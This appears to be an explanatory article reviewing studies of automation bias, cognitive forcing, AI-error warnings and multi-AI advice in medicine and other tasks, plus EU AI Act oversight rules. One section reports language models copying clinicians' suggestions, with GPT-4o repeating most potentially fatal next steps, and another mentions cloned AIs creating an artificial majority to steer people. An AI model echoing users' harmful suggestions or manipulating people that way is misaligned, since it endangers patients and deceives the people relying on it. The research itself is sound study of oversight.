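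Half the participants saw the AI's verdict before they heard the recording. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the verdict and could change their answer.

### Accuracy fell along with the AI's

The participants' average accuracy dropped from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. They never passed both tests of success, because they did worse than the AI at the start, when it was 90% accurate, and worse than unaided listeners once it had begun to fail.

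| | Saw the AI's verdict first | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in the last ten recordings | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Volunteered that the AI had got worse | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Said so when asked about changes | 41.7% | 33.3% |

The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so accuracy on them is simply the share of errors that physicians caught. Those who judged first caught about half, little better than tossing a coin. The gap between the groups could still be due to chance, since a 95% interval calculated from the published averages runs from 27 points worse for judging first to 2 points better. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that judging first did harm, but it makes a large benefit unlikely.

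The mismatched pictures don't easily explain the failure. In the group that judged first, the initial answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, even though the last block had the same mismatch. These participants often started with the right answer and abandoned it when the AI gave a different one.

### Doubting oneself before the AI

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants lost confidence in themselves faster than they lost trust in the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in the initial answers had fallen significantly by the third block, although those answers were no less accurate. Trust in the AI did not fall significantly until the fourth block.

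Confidence in the final answers may not have fallen faster than trust in the AI. Over the whole experiment, confidence fell by 0.35 points and trust by 0.37, both on five-point scales. Participants rated their confidence after every recording but their trust only after every fifth, so a fall in confidence was easier to detect. The blocks also always came in the same order, so tiredness may have caused some of the loss of confidence.

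Even so, the advertised accuracy gave participants a good reason to doubt themselves. Suppose a doctor is right 80% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and thinks their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 recordings, she expects 192 in which only the AI is right and 32 in which only she is. When they disagree, she should expect the AI to be right six times out of seven. But if its accuracy has fallen to 50%, she is right in four out of five disagreements.

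The physician has good reason to keep her own answer only if she notices that the 96% no longer holds. The number of disagreements can help her notice this.

| AI's accuracy | Expected disagreements in ten recordings |
|---|---|
| 96% (as advertised) | 2.2 |
| 90% | 2.6 |
| 60% | 4.4 |
| 50% | 5.0 |
| 0% | 8.0 |

People who judged first could have counted their disagreements with the AI, but the count wouldn't have shown whether they or the AI was wrong. The procedure that Schlicker and colleagues describe gave no feedback on answers, so a doctor who disagreed with the AI eight times out of ten might have decided that the recordings had become harder or that she was listening badly.

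Real malfunctions may be subtler than a fall to 0%, and doctors normally know more about a patient than age group and sex. Nearly half of the participants reported no professional experience. Experience made no measurable difference to the results, but the 11 experienced physicians are too few to show whether it matters.

### Cognitive forcing in the meal experiment

Cognitive forcing came from medicine, where it includes checklists, pauses before a diagnosis and requirements to rule out an alternative. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) adapted it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

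Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs, in which they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

| Found the right ingredient | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| In all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

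Forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but raised overall accuracy by only one point. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so a 19-point gain on those meals should have added nearly five points overall. People with forcing therefore probably made less use of the AI when it was right. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait.

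Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They trusted and preferred the forcing designs only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. But people who trusted or preferred a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a hospital that chose software by user satisfaction might choose badly.

Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing improved complete answers, which included the replacement, more for people who enjoy effortful thinking than for those who don't. Both groups gained about the same in finding the right ingredient.

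### Why forcing might work for meals and fail for heart sounds

When the AI misjudged a meal, it had overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised, so someone who had already noticed the rice could see that it was missing from the list. A doctor who hears no murmur has no comparable evidence of a mistake when the AI reports one. She can replay the recording, but a faint sound may still be ambiguous, and she has been told to expect an AI that is almost always right.

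The comparison groups in the two experiments also differed. Participants who saw the heart-sound AI's verdict first still had to listen to the recording before answering, so they already did some of the work that forcing is meant to make people do. In the meal experiment, people who got immediate advice could accept it after barely looking at the photograph.

The results conflict less than they seem to, because in both experiments many people gave up an answer they could have got right alone. When the AI was wrong, people in the meal experiment scored 27% even with forcing, compared with 49% for people without AI.

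### The order of advice in diagnosis

Pesapane's radiologists followed wrong advice almost as often when they read the mammogram before seeing the advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also found little difference between the two orders. In that trial, 70 American doctors worked through up to six written cases in an hour with a customised version of GPT-4.

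Doctors scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% for doctors without AI. The three-point difference could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

That result doesn't show that seeing advice first is safer. The researchers planted no errors in the AI's advice, and the AI alone scored 87%, so anything that made doctors follow it more would tend to raise their scores. Among doctors who answered first, the advice raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12.

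In this trial, the AI often repeated the diagnoses that doctors had typed in. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied that problem in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published medical cases and 21 versions of eight models, all older than today's best. They gave each model a case alone, then the same case with a simulated clinician's notes, and told it to do its own analysis.

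When the notes left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 percentage points less often on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed. GPT-4o also repeated 78% of the suggested next steps that doctors had rated as potentially fatal. When the notes contained the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 points more often, but some of that gain probably came from copying.

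Judging first can therefore make the AI's second opinion less accurate if the doctor shows the AI her judgement. In three models, Lopez and colleagues recovered the lost accuracy by changing the instructions, for example to say that the clinician was unsure. A doctor could also record her judgement where the model can't see it.

### Warnings that the AI makes mistakes

Warning people about AI errors takes less time than making them judge first. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested warnings on members of the public in three experiments. Participants classified pictures of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI gave wrong advice on ten of 60 samples, and those ten all had the same nearly even mix of cells. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

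| Errors on the mix that the AI got wrong | With AI | After the AI was switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: told "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: told "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
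| Experiment 3: never had AI | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments are encouraging, although the difference between "20% wrong" and "80% correct" was not statistically significant. The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that never had AI. The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than the group that never had AI. The warned group did not make significantly more errors than that group, but it also did not differ significantly from the unwarned group.

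Unlike most of the physicians, these participants noticed the AI's mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those with AI said they had detected errors, and they estimated on average that about 20% of its advice was wrong, close to the true 17%. They still misjudged about a third of the samples on which the AI was wrong, although people without AI found the task easy.

### Advice from several AIs

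Disagreement between AIs could show which cases need a closer look. In *More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026), 348 online participants in Japan predicted people's incomes, whether defendants would reoffend, or whether speed daters wanted to meet again. They answered first, then saw advice from one, three or five AIs. Each AI was right 70% of the time, compared with 64% for participants on their own.

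People made better decisions with advice from three AIs than from one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but the difference on the reoffending task was not significant. Decisions with five AIs were not significantly better than with one on any task. With three AIs, people's response to the advice depended heavily on whether all three agreed.

| Task | Kept a right answer against three wrong AIs | Kept it against two of three | Switched to the right answer when all three gave it | Switched when two of three did |
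|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

A dissenting AI reduced over-reliance, but it also made people less willing to accept good advice. When five AIs split three to two, participants lost confidence, and their final answers were no more accurate than their first ones.

Following a unanimous panel of AIs is often sensible. If three AIs are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated errors, they are right in 93% of the cases where they all agree. If they are copies of one model that always give the same answer, they are still right only 70% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba warn that because AIs are easy to copy, someone could create an artificial majority to steer people.

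### What Article 14 expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI, which includes some systems used in medicine, hiring and policing. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Providers, the companies that supply these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. They must build in safeguards where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer (the organisation using the system) to carry out, or do both.

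Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to monitor it for "anomalies, dysfunctions and unexpected performance" and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biological features, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

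Article 26 of the EU AI Act also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, an online compliance guide.

None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. The National Law Review reports that the 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. The 2028 date would probably apply to a heart-sound AI sold as a medical device.

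The experiments suggest that a provider could meet the wording about awareness without making oversight effective. Participants in the third warning experiment knew that the AI made mistakes and still followed many of them. The physicians could override the AI on every recording, but most did not notice that it was failing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily assess whether oversight is effective. A regulator could ask for the catch rate in a trial with planted errors, which would be a harder requirement to meet than providing evidence of training or a stop button.

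Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual doctors to detect a malfunction, because they can monitor many cases at once. In the earlier example, a doctor who expects about two disagreements in ten recordings would see four or more about one time in six, even if the AI were working as advertised. A hospital that pooled 200 recordings would expect about 45 disagreements and would rarely see more than 57 by chance, but it would see about 88 if the AI's accuracy fell to 60%.

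Judging first may be useful even if it doesn't improve the doctor's own decision, because the hospital can count disagreements only if doctors record an answer before they see the AI's. A rise in disagreements could also mean that the patients or the doctors had changed. To find the cause, the hospital would have to check some of the disputed cases by another method, such as an ultrasound scan of the heart.
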